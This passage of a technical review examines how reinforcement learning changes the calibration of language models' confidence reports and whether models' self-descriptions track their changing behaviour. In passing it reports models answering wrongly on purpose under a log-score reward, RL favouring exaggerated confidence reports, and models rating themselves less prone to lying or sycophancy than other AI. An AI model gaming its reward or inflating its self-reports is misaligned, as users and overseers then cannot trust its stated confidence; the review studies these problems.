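The reports probably started at around 90%, which left them little room to rise. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics run, accuracy rose by 27 points while the limit on the average report hardly moved, so ECE fell by more than half. Accuracy rose towards the reports instead of leaving them behind. On general questions, Wang and colleagues' model gained no accuracy from its mathematics training and became less calibrated.

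Discrimination improved in Fan and colleagues' runs but fell almost to chance in Ma and colleagues'. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA ended up with confidence reports that carried no information.

### Explanations for high confidence

Token probabilities are the easiest case to explain, because reinforcement learning acts on them directly. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and tracked the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. After 240 steps, the model's confidence was close to 100% for both right and wrong answers.

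Zhou and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a fifth, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it has fallen by a fifth. These limits mirror each other, so they don't by themselves favour rises, although Zhou and colleagues call them asymmetric. A percentage limit does favour tokens that the model already prefers, because a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, while one at 0.01 can only reach 0.012.

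Ma and colleagues argue that a reward for correctness drives the model towards a single correct output with probability 1. But their appendix shows that any mixture of correct outputs earns the same reward, so the reward allows this collapse without requiring it. The collapse wouldn't be a calibration error on questions the model always gets right, but they suggest that the certainty spreads to similar questions, on which the model is wrong.

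Neither account directly explains the written reports. A correctness reward is the same whether the model writes "60%" or "95%", so it doesn't penalize a confident error more than a hesitant one. It can still change the reports, because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole output, including the report. If right answers come with slightly higher reported confidence than wrong ones, rewarding right answers also makes high reports more common.

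*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) attributes overconfidence to a small set of components inside the network that produce high confidence scores whether or not the answer is correct. It reports that changing only the ten most important ones greatly improved calibration. The models had already gone through post-training, so the experiments can't show whether that training created these components.

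### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why one training signal should struggle to improve both accuracy and calibration. They consider a single question on which the model is overconfident, meaning its average report c̄ is above its success rate p. They also assume that right answers tend to carry higher reports than wrong ones (the covariance of z and c is positive). They conclude that the gradients for accuracy and calibration then point in partly opposite directions, so a small step that improves one makes the other worse.

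Suppose that calibration error is the squared gap (c̄ − p)². Their proof takes the inner product of the two gradients, using a measure of distance based on changes in the probabilities of outputs, and arrives at

−2(c̄ − p) · Cov(z, c)

This is negative for an overconfident model. However, the proof differentiates the calibration error only with respect to c̄ and holds p fixed, although p also depends on the weights. The longer proof in the appendix takes the same step. It cites a third assumption to justify it, but lists only two. With both terms included, the gradient of −(c̄ − p)² is

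−2(c̄ − p)(∇c̄ − ∇p)

and its inner product with the accuracy gradient ∇p becomes

2(c̄ − p)[Var(z) − Cov(z, c)]

Let d be the average report on right answers minus the average report on wrong ones. Then Cov(z, c) = p(1 − p)d, while Var(z) = p(1 − p), so the product equals

2(c̄ − p) · p(1 − p)(1 − d)

Reports lie between 0 and 1, so d can't exceed 1 and the product can't be negative. Under the proposition's assumptions, a small step towards higher accuracy never makes an overconfident model's calibration worse.

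For example, suppose a model solves a question 40% of the time, and its reported confidence averages 93% on right answers and 88% on wrong ones, or 90% overall. A training step that raises accuracy by one point then raises average confidence by only 0.05 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks. This happened in Fan and colleagues' mathematics run, where better answers removed much of the overconfidence.

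The original formula describes a narrower problem, in which training can lower the average reported confidence only by making low-confidence outputs more likely. Training then also favours outputs that are more often wrong. But a good training method can lower the confidence reported for an answer without making that answer less likely.

RLCR also applies the Brier penalty to each answer rather than to the average report. If the model reports the same confidence c whether its answer is right or wrong, the penalty is 2c − 1 smaller for a right answer than for a wrong one. At a report of 90%, the penalty adds 0.8 to the incentive to be right. It works against accuracy only when reports are below 50%.

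The trade-off still appears in the measurements, but the corrected proposition doesn't explain it. Ma and colleagues' GRPO model answered 60.4% of the mathematics problems correctly when it wasn't asked for its confidence and 57.4% when it was. It had never trained on prompts that asked for confidence, so 60.4% is the fairer figure to compare with RLCR's 56.5%. Fan and colleagues also found lower accuracy with RLCR, by 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.8 in programming, while Wang and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy.

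A more likely cause is that the combined reward credits or penalizes the reasoning for the confidence report. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, three with a report of 90% and one with a report of 50%. A correctness reward would give every output an advantage of zero. Under RLCR the rewards are 0.99 and 0.75, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the last output has an advantage of −1.73. A single wrong answer among four would get the same advantage under a correctness reward. The update therefore discourages the correct reasoning in the last output because its confidence report was low.

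### Separate rewards for the answer and the report

Ma and colleagues' own method, *decoupled calibration policy optimization* (DCPO), removes this kind of interference. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes eight outputs for each question, and a program checks the answers.
2. Each reasoning-and-answer segment earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
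3. Each report earns −|c − t|. The target t lies halfway between the group's accuracy and the answer's own score of 1 or 0.
4. The algorithm computes separate advantages for the two rewards, and a mask applies each one only to the tokens of its own segment.

DCPO uses the same halfway target as Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning, but computes it from the current model's answers, so the target stays up to date as the model changes. The mask separates the rewards for the two segments, but each reward can still affect both segments because they share the network's weights.

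On the five mathematics tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with an ECE of 0.435 for the starting model. RLCR had almost the same ECE, 0.139, so the main benefit of separation was higher accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. With Qwen3-14B, their results on the same tests average 64.5% accuracy for DCPO, 64.3% for GRPO and 59.8% for RLCR.

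The reward for the report is flawed because it uses an absolute difference, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the success rate is 70% and the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The targets are then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. An honest report of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, but a report of 85% lowers it to 0.15. Ma and colleagues' theorem that the best report is calibrated assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't apply to the reward they used. Fan and colleagues keep the halfway target in their own method but use a squared difference, which makes the best report match the success rate on average.

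Two other groups have since tested DCPO on Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE:

| Tests | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Wang and colleagues, general questions | 43.9%, 0.515 | 44.0%, 0.312 | 44.0%, 0.324 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
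| Fan and colleagues, programming | 58.1%, 0.182 | 55.3%, 0.075 | 57.6%, 0.153 |

DCPO's accuracy was close to or above that of correctness-only training in all four comparisons. Its calibration was less reliable, and in Fan and colleagues' mathematics run, its ECE was slightly worse than with no calibration reward. Both groups were comparing DCPO with their own methods or building on it, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its designers did.

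### When a model uses only a few confidence values

A calibration reward can lower a model's average reported confidence without making that confidence more responsive to difficulty. Wang and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B through RLCR training and found that ECE fell while AUROC did not rise. The model kept using only a few confidence values for each question and increased its reward mainly by shifting probability among them.

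They then compared results on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The confidence gap was therefore about a quarter of the accuracy gap, slightly below the ratio of 0.30 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in their trained volunteers.

Discrimination did improve in other results, with AUROC averaging 0.82 across eight mathematics test sets after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the starting model. The flat training curve may reflect the particular questions used to measure it, so it is weak evidence that RLCR can't teach discrimination. The comparison between the two problem sets is more direct evidence that the reports adapt too little to difficulty.

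Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how the model samples its reports. Let πᵢ be the probability that it reports value i, and let uᵢ be the expected reward for that value. J is the average reward over all the values it might report. If ηᵢ is the network's raw score for value i, before the network converts scores to probabilities, the gradient is

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Rarely sampled values get little support because of the first factor. For a value that the model reports nearly every time, the second factor is close to zero, because the average reward is almost the same as that value's own reward. So when a model habitually reports a bad value, training does little to make that value less likely or to make better, rarely sampled values more likely.

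This happens because GRPO scores each output relative to the others in its group. If the model reports 95% confidence in 99 of 100 outputs, about 92% of groups of eight contain no other value. In those groups, every right answer earns the same reward, as does every wrong answer, so the rewards give no evidence that a report of 30% would have done better.

Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues run a fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT, which gives the model a wider range of confidence values to sample. In the raw fine-tuning data, 61% of the confidence targets were 0 or 1 because the model always or never solved many of the questions, so they drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. RLCR training from this starting point raised the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the mathematics test sets from 0.77 to 0.96.

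These targets go out of date during reinforcement learning, but that did little lasting harm here. After CalibSFT alone, accuracy on mathematics was 58.5% and ECE was 0.142. RLCR training then raised accuracy by almost nine points and lowered ECE to 0.086, so the confidence reports kept up with the rise in accuracy once the model had a range of values to choose from.

### Training the answers first and the reports afterwards

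A developer can finish training a model's answers before training its confidence reports, so that the reports don't have to track changing accuracy. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method suited to this. The model first answers a question, and training then treats that answer as part of the input. The model reports its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and a logarithmic score rewards only those confidence tokens.

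The answer is already fixed when the reward applies, so the model can't get a higher reward by answering badly and reporting low confidence. This makes the logarithmic score safe here, although it led to deliberate wrong answers when Tan and colleagues used it at full weight in a joint reward. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before this training, the model's confidence reports on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59.

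Wang and colleagues applied this method to a Qwen3-8B model that had already finished RLVR, and compared it with joint training:

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | General questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| Answers first, reports afterwards | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.81 | 43.7% | 0.240 | 0.70 |
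| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.71 |
| CalibSFT, then answers first, reports afterwards | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.87 | 45.6% | 0.189 | 0.74 |

Neither order was clearly better. Without CalibSFT, joint training gave better calibration on mathematics and worse calibration on general questions. The order mattered less than whether the model had already learned to use a wide range of confidence values.

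In Damani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training the reports after RLVR barely improved discrimination. Their model's reports were at chance when this second stage began, while Wang and colleagues' model already had an AUROC of 0.73 on mathematics. The difference fits Damani and colleagues' suggestion that a model may vary its outputs too little just after RLVR.

The second stage also has to leave the answers unchanged. In one comparison, Ma and colleagues took a model after 120 steps of GRPO and trained it for 80 more on the Brier score alone. Accuracy was 56.3% and ECE was 0.223, both worse than with DCPO. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, as it did for Damani and colleagues under a similar reward, perhaps because the model's initial confidence reports were high.

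Supervised fine-tuning can also be the second stage. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. They measured confidence as a token probability, so the model never wrote a number. On multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the chosen option. On open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

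| Further training on the same data | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE under GRPO to the rise in accuracy, since AUROC hardly changed. For the open-ended tasks, they fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions cut it to 83.1%.

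Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to their training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model's probabilities match frequencies in the data. If 70% of the answers to some kind of question are labelled correct, the best probability for "Yes" is 70%. Reinforcement learning instead moves probability towards whatever gets more reward. If a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, then at a success rate of 70% the model maximizes its expected reward by always answering "Yes". The best probability for "Yes" therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as the success rate passes 50%, and Xie and colleagues saw a jump near that point on TriviaQA.

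Such jumps limit what users can do with the confidence. In one system, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of TriviaQA questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%, so a developer could choose how cautious to make the system.

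### Reading confidence without asking for a number

The success of token probabilities suggests that some of the trouble comes from asking the model to write a number. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), untrained models' written confidence reports correlated only 0.04 with accuracy. After training with a linear probe as the readout, the correlation was 0.73. Both the training and the readout changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

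Fan and colleagues tested the two separately. Their method, *CREDO*, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, H for high confidence and L for low. After the answer and a short analysis of possible errors, the confidence is the probability of H relative to L:

c = π(H) / [π(H) + π(L)]

A written report is one draw from the model's distribution over numbers. This readout uses the probabilities themselves, so it can take any value between 0 and 1, and one can compute exactly how a small change in the weights would change it. CREDO therefore trains the readout by ordinary regression, minimizing (c − t)², where c is the readout and t is a halfway target like DCPO's. Each output directly corrects the readout towards its target, even if the model has never produced a confidence near that target. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the analysis, with separate rewards.

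The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with one training run for each method:

| Training and readout | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, written number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| GRPO, average over the numbers it might write | 71.7% | 0.170 | 0.886 |
| GRPO, separate confidence layer | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO's two tokens, trained by reward only | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
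| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

The first two rows use the same model. Averaging over the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities, improved discrimination without further training, so writing a single number had discarded useful information. ECE barely improved, because the average was still too high. The two special tokens didn't solve that problem without regression either, and their ECE was worse than that of GRPO's written numbers.

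A small extra layer, trained to predict correctness without affecting how the model learned to answer, achieved most of CREDO's improvement in calibration. A model trained only for correctness can therefore contain much better information about its errors than its written reports convey.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about written reports trained with a reward equivalent to RLCR's. Before training, the network's internal state at the confidence token favoured high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong. Training separated the states for right and wrong answers while leaving most of the network's internal representations intact. The share of wrong answers with reported confidence above 70%, which they classed as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

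CREDO also uses the reported confidence to train the answers, giving more weight to outputs whose result differs from it, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success. Without this weighting, accuracy was 72.1%, close to GRPO's 71.7%, and ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.122. CREDO's higher accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from the weighting rather than the readout. When Fan and colleagues added the same weighting to RLCR and DCPO, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Those models reported too few distinct confidence values for the weights to vary much within a group of outputs.

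## When training changes a model, does its description of itself change too?

Joint training keeps confidence reports current by adjusting them along with the answers. Developers also train models in ways that involve no self-description, and the reports then stay accurate only if they change as a side effect. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether this happens with OpenAI's GPT-4o (*Looking Inward*, 2024).

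They began by training GPT-4o to predict its own behavior. For example, given a list of countries, it had to give the second letter of the country it would name next. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. After training on 30,000 examples, its accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They then fine-tuned this GPT-4o model on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples changed how it answered but included no self-prediction tasks. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

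The self-predictions therefore moved toward the new behaviour, but at least 43% of them matched neither the old behaviour nor the new. The result was similar for GPT-4 and weak for the older GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning could also have improved the predictions by making the model's behaviour more uniform and so easier to guess. To check for this, Binder and colleagues chose test prompts on which the most common answer was equally frequent before and after fine-tuning. The predictions still favoured the new behaviour.

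The paper's appendix reports a more serious limit. Models lost the ability to predict their own behaviour when training used more than 1,000 examples to change it. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples lessened this effect. A normal training run uses far more than 1,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show that self-descriptions would survive one.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model predicts itself by *self-simulation*, meaning that it works out internally what it would answer and then reads off the second letter. A prediction made this way would reflect any change in the weights, because it uses the same computation as the answer. In support, they found that Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. Llama was also less accurate than GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o's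 behaviour.

However, the models did no better than always guessing the most common response when they had to predict properties of long outputs or whether their own answer to a question would be correct. Predicting whether an answer will be correct is a confidence report. Unlike the answer's second letter, its correctness depends on the world as well as on the answer.

### Does a model describe itself or AI models in general?

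Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. An accurate self-description can thus come from knowing how such models usually behave.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked for knowledge specific to the model speaking. They used nine tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving in to users, and measured how often each model showed the behaviour under various conditions. In one test, the conditions were exam subjects, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. They then asked for a prediction of each rate and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

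To test whether it mattered that models were describing themselves, they also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared each model's behaviour with what other models said. The table shows correlations averaged over the tests and the 12 model configurations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Information supplied | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Prediction from elsewhere |
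|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 (a separate model acting as analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' reports about themselves) |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself never did better than the alternatives. Averaging the other models' measured rates, without questioning any model, gave a correlation of 0.53. The most capable models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

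The gap between 0.04 and 0.16 in the first row is partly due to wording. When Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the description to avoid addressing the model as "you", questions about the model and about AI agents in general scored 0.07 and 0.06. But asking about the model itself did change the predicted rates. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

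The exam test is the closest of the nine to a confidence report, but it could reveal little self-knowledge because different models largely agreed on which subjects were hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. A model can therefore rank subjects reasonably well from a general sense of difficulty. That sense would be much less useful for tracking changes in the model, because a model has no reason to change its beliefs about AI agents in general when its own accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

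### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their own tendencies, developers can try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. They chose a tendency that differs between models, the *acquiescence gap*. This is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". In training, the model received several questions of one kind and had to state how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The target was the rate they had measured before training.

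They then tested the models on 40 categories of question that they had left out of the training. They compared the reports with the old behaviour, which had supplied the targets, and with the behaviour they measured again after fine-tuning:

| Model | Change in behaviour | Before training: reports and behaviour | After training: reports and old behaviour | After training: reports and new behaviour |
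|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |

The first column of figures is the average change in the acquiescence gap, and the other three are correlations. Training changed every model's behaviour, and every model predicted its own behaviour better afterwards.

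Blandfort and Pawar's table doesn't support their conclusion that the less a model's behaviour changes, the closer its reports come to the training target. DeepSeek's behaviour changed least, but its reports matched their target worst. Qwen's behaviour changed more than twice as much as Gemma's, and its reports matched slightly better. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the change in behaviour and the match with the target is +0.4, but their conclusion requires a negative correlation. Four models are too few to establish either pattern. DeepSeek's reports started out with a negative correlation, so it may simply have learned the task less well.

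They also write that Llama, which changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. But Llama's reports fit its new behaviour (0.934) better than its old behaviour (0.736), and 0.934 is probably an underestimate because they measured the new behaviour on a smaller sample. Qwen's reports are the ones that fit its old behaviour better (0.949, against 0.851 for its new behaviour).

A narrower version of their claim holds. The two correlations after training differ by 0.198 for Llama, 0.098 for Qwen, 0.007 for Gemma and 0.006 for DeepSeek, and the models rank in the same order by how much their behaviour changed. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this, because when behaviour hardly changes, both correlations compare the reports with nearly the same numbers.

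Oddly, Llama's reports fit behaviour they were never trained on better than they fit their training targets. Learning to state a tendency may have pulled the behaviour towards the statement, or fine-tuning may have made Llama's behaviour more ordinary and so easier to predict. A separate test of demographic bias favours the second explanation, because the average behaviour of other models also predicted Llama's behaviour better after fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar subtracted this effect on that test and still found gains in self-prediction of 0.07 to 0.29 across all four models. They found no consistent gain on other tests.

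Because a correlation ignores the overall level of the reports, these figures say more about discrimination than about calibration.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training. Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on the main tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. They hypothesize that a network computes its response to a prompt while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect a report to information that is already present. A rate over many situations isn't present in any single computation, so under this hypothesis training can only teach it as a fact to remember. The hypothesis suggests why some self-descriptions would follow a change in the weights while others would not.

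### The fixed-point problem

If training has changed a model's behaviour, a developer can measure the behaviour again and retrain the model's self-reports to match, but that may change the behaviour once more. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The developer wants a *fixed point*, a state in which training the model on a description of its behaviour leaves that behaviour as described.

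How strongly the behaviour responds to the report determines whether repeated rounds of training reach a report that matches the behaviour. Suppose that after training on a report s, the model shows the behaviour at a rate of 0.3 + 0.4s. The developer measures this rate, uses it as the next report, and repeats the process. In the last column, the rate is 1.1 − 1.2s instead, which could happen if a model that reports high confidence checks its work less carefully.

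| Round | Rate if it equals 0.3 + 0.4s | Rate if it equals 1.1 − 1.2s |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.504 | 0.251 |

Both rules have a fixed point at 0.5. With 0.3 + 0.4s, each round shrinks the distance from 0.5 to 40% of what it was, so the reports settle there. With 1.1 − 1.2s, each round overshoots 0.5 and ends 20% farther away, until the rate swings between its limits of 0 and 1.

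The developer can still reach 0.5 under the unstable rule by moving the report only halfway to the newly measured rate each time. Starting from 0.9, the next three reports would be 0.46, 0.504 and 0.4996. Reinforcement learning on the model's current answers resembles this approach because it makes many small corrections instead of a few complete ones.

Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so they didn't measure how strongly a model's reports affect its behaviour. The effect is probably weaker for success rates than for tendencies such as agreeableness. A model that learns to say it usually agrees may come to agree more often, but learning to say "80%" doesn't give it the knowledge to be right 80% of the time. Most changes in the success rate during training have other causes, and the reports have to keep up with them.

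### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the same loop in predictions about people. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining then means choosing the parameters that minimize the average loss ℓ on the outcomes the previous model produced:

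θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with outcomes Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. Its predictions are then the best ones for the outcomes it causes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how far the outcomes can move for a given change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change when the model or the data change. After each round, the distance to the stable model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before.

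For a single report scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The sensitivity ε is the absolute value of the coefficient of s, which is 0.4 in the rule that converged and 1.2 in the one that didn't.

Without some limit on sensitivity, there may be no stable point. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Belot's rule that it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50% has the same problem.

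The theorem is of limited help with a whole language model. *Performative Prediction* shows that convergence can fail if any of the theorem's conditions isn't met, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also finds no guarantee in that case. One condition is that the loss curves upwards everywhere as the parameters vary, and a neural network's loss generally doesn't. The theory also assumes that the same parameters always produce the same distribution of outcomes. In the simplified rules above, the report alone determines the behaviour, but a real model's behaviour after training also depends on the weights that training started from.

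Mixtures of models have a guarantee that doesn't require these conditions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes work by Farina and Perdomo on training methods whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A mixture that picks at random among the models such a method has produced is approximately stable, however the outcomes respond. In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, a suitable mixture reports slightly below ½ and slightly above ½ equally often, much like Foster and Hart's forecast-hedging. Half of the outcomes are then 1, so the mixture is nearly calibrated when its reports are pooled, but each model in it is off by about 50 percentage points.

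### Honest reports that score badly

A stable report describes the behaviour correctly, but it may not get the best score. Suppose the rate after training is 0.2 + 0.6s, where s is the model's report. The sensitivity is 0.6, so retraining converges, again to an honest report of 0.5, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. A report of 1 leads to a rate of 0.8, so it is 20 points too high, but its penalty is lower, at 0.20. A report of 0 has the same penalty.

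A report of 0.5 has the highest penalty under this rule. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with the same property and identifies the risky sensitivities as those between γ/(2β) and γ/β, or between ½ and 1 for squared error. Retraining then reliably converges to the worst point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, a different report can score higher than the honest one, even when there is only one honest report and the response to reports is weak enough for retraining to converge.

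The report a model learns depends on whether training accounts for the report's effect on the model's behaviour. A developer who measures the behaviour and then trains the report to match it treats the measurements as fixed, and so ignores this effect. Treutlein and Hudson analyse this kind of training in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* and find that it leads to fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that using performative stability as the criterion, instead of the best score, rewards honest reports.

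Reinforcement learning could favour the exaggerated report instead. If a model writes its confidence before it answers, and a high number makes it try harder, outputs with that number will succeed more often and earn more reward. Asking for confidence after the answer prevents this, because the report can no longer affect that answer. The general problem, that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, is harder to remove. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how to make the correct forecast well defined by conditioning on information that separates the forecast from the outcome, but proves that ordinary proper scoring rules fail to elicit it even then.

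Philosophers of rational belief discuss an extreme case called Leap. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he believes to degree x that he will succeed, his chance of success is exactly x. Any degree of confidence he has is therefore accurate, and retraining a model in his position would leave its report unchanged, whatever that report was.

Calibration gives Bob no reason to choose one belief over another. His expected Brier penalty is x(1 − x), as for any honest model, so it is zero whether he is certain of success or certain of failure, and higher for an honest 50%. His reason to believe he will succeed has to come from wanting to cross the chasm, just as a model's training needs a separate reward for correct answers.

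### Which confidence signals would update by themselves?

When training changes a model, whether its confidence reports change to match may depend on what it learned to base them on. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated this in ten open models. Each model stated its confidence before answering a multiple-choice question, and training pushed this number towards the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option.

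They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whether or not they favour the correct option. For M options and probabilities with entropy H, it equals

1 − H / log M

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all its probability on one option. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 1% on that question and a consistency of 0.88.

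On medical questions from specialties absent from the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and at 0.81 with their accuracy. It was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication, so the model had practised on very similar questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence went back to tracking consistency on medical and general science questions.

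Confidence began to track consistency early in training. On the medical and general science questions, it began to track accuracy only later, and only for the questions in the training data. Confidence taken from the middle of the network also tracked consistency, so this tracking doesn't depend on reading the final answer probabilities.

Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because the network gets it from its own state. They compare accuracy on familiar topics to what an outside observer could learn from the model's results. They trained a modified copy to predict the original model, which stayed fixed, so they didn't test what happens when the original's answers change.

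Suppose a model gives the four options of a chemistry question probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, with 30% on the correct one. Its consistency is 0.01. Further training then raises the correct option to 90% and divides the rest equally, which raises consistency to 0.69. A confidence report based on consistency in the network's current state would also rise, without any new training in reporting confidence. A report based on a learned fact, such as "about 30% on chemistry", would stay the same and be out of date.

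But a signal can update with the model and still be inaccurate. If training had moved 90% of the probability to a wrong option, consistency would have risen by the same amount while accuracy fell to about 3%. Reinforcement learning can do something similar. In one GRPO run, Zhou, Lu and colleagues found token probabilities close to 100% for both right and wrong answers. A report based on consistency would follow that change and become overconfident.

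Training might also break the connection between consistency and the model's reports. It could change how the network represents consistency, or how often consistent answers are right, and the model would then need new examples to correct its reports. Such a break may have occurred in Binder and colleagues' models when longer fine-tuning destroyed their self-predictions.

Information about a model's performance can be kept in an external record instead of in the weights. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) proposes an estimator that looks up past outcomes, so a newly graded result can affect the next estimate without any training. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that a separate model, given the measured record, predicted a model's behaviour better than that model did itself. But the record still describes whichever versions of the model produced it, so after a large change in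 the weights, estimates based on old entries would be misleading until enough new results had replaced them.

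## How can calibration be measured during training and from one version to the next?

To find out whether confidence reports keep up with a changing model, an evaluator has to test every checkpoint in the same way and keep the individual results. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Before training starts, set aside a fixed set of questions and keep them out of the training data. Use other questions to choose the prompts and settings.
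2. At each checkpoint, draw several answers to every question, always with the same prompt, sampling settings, tools and grading method.
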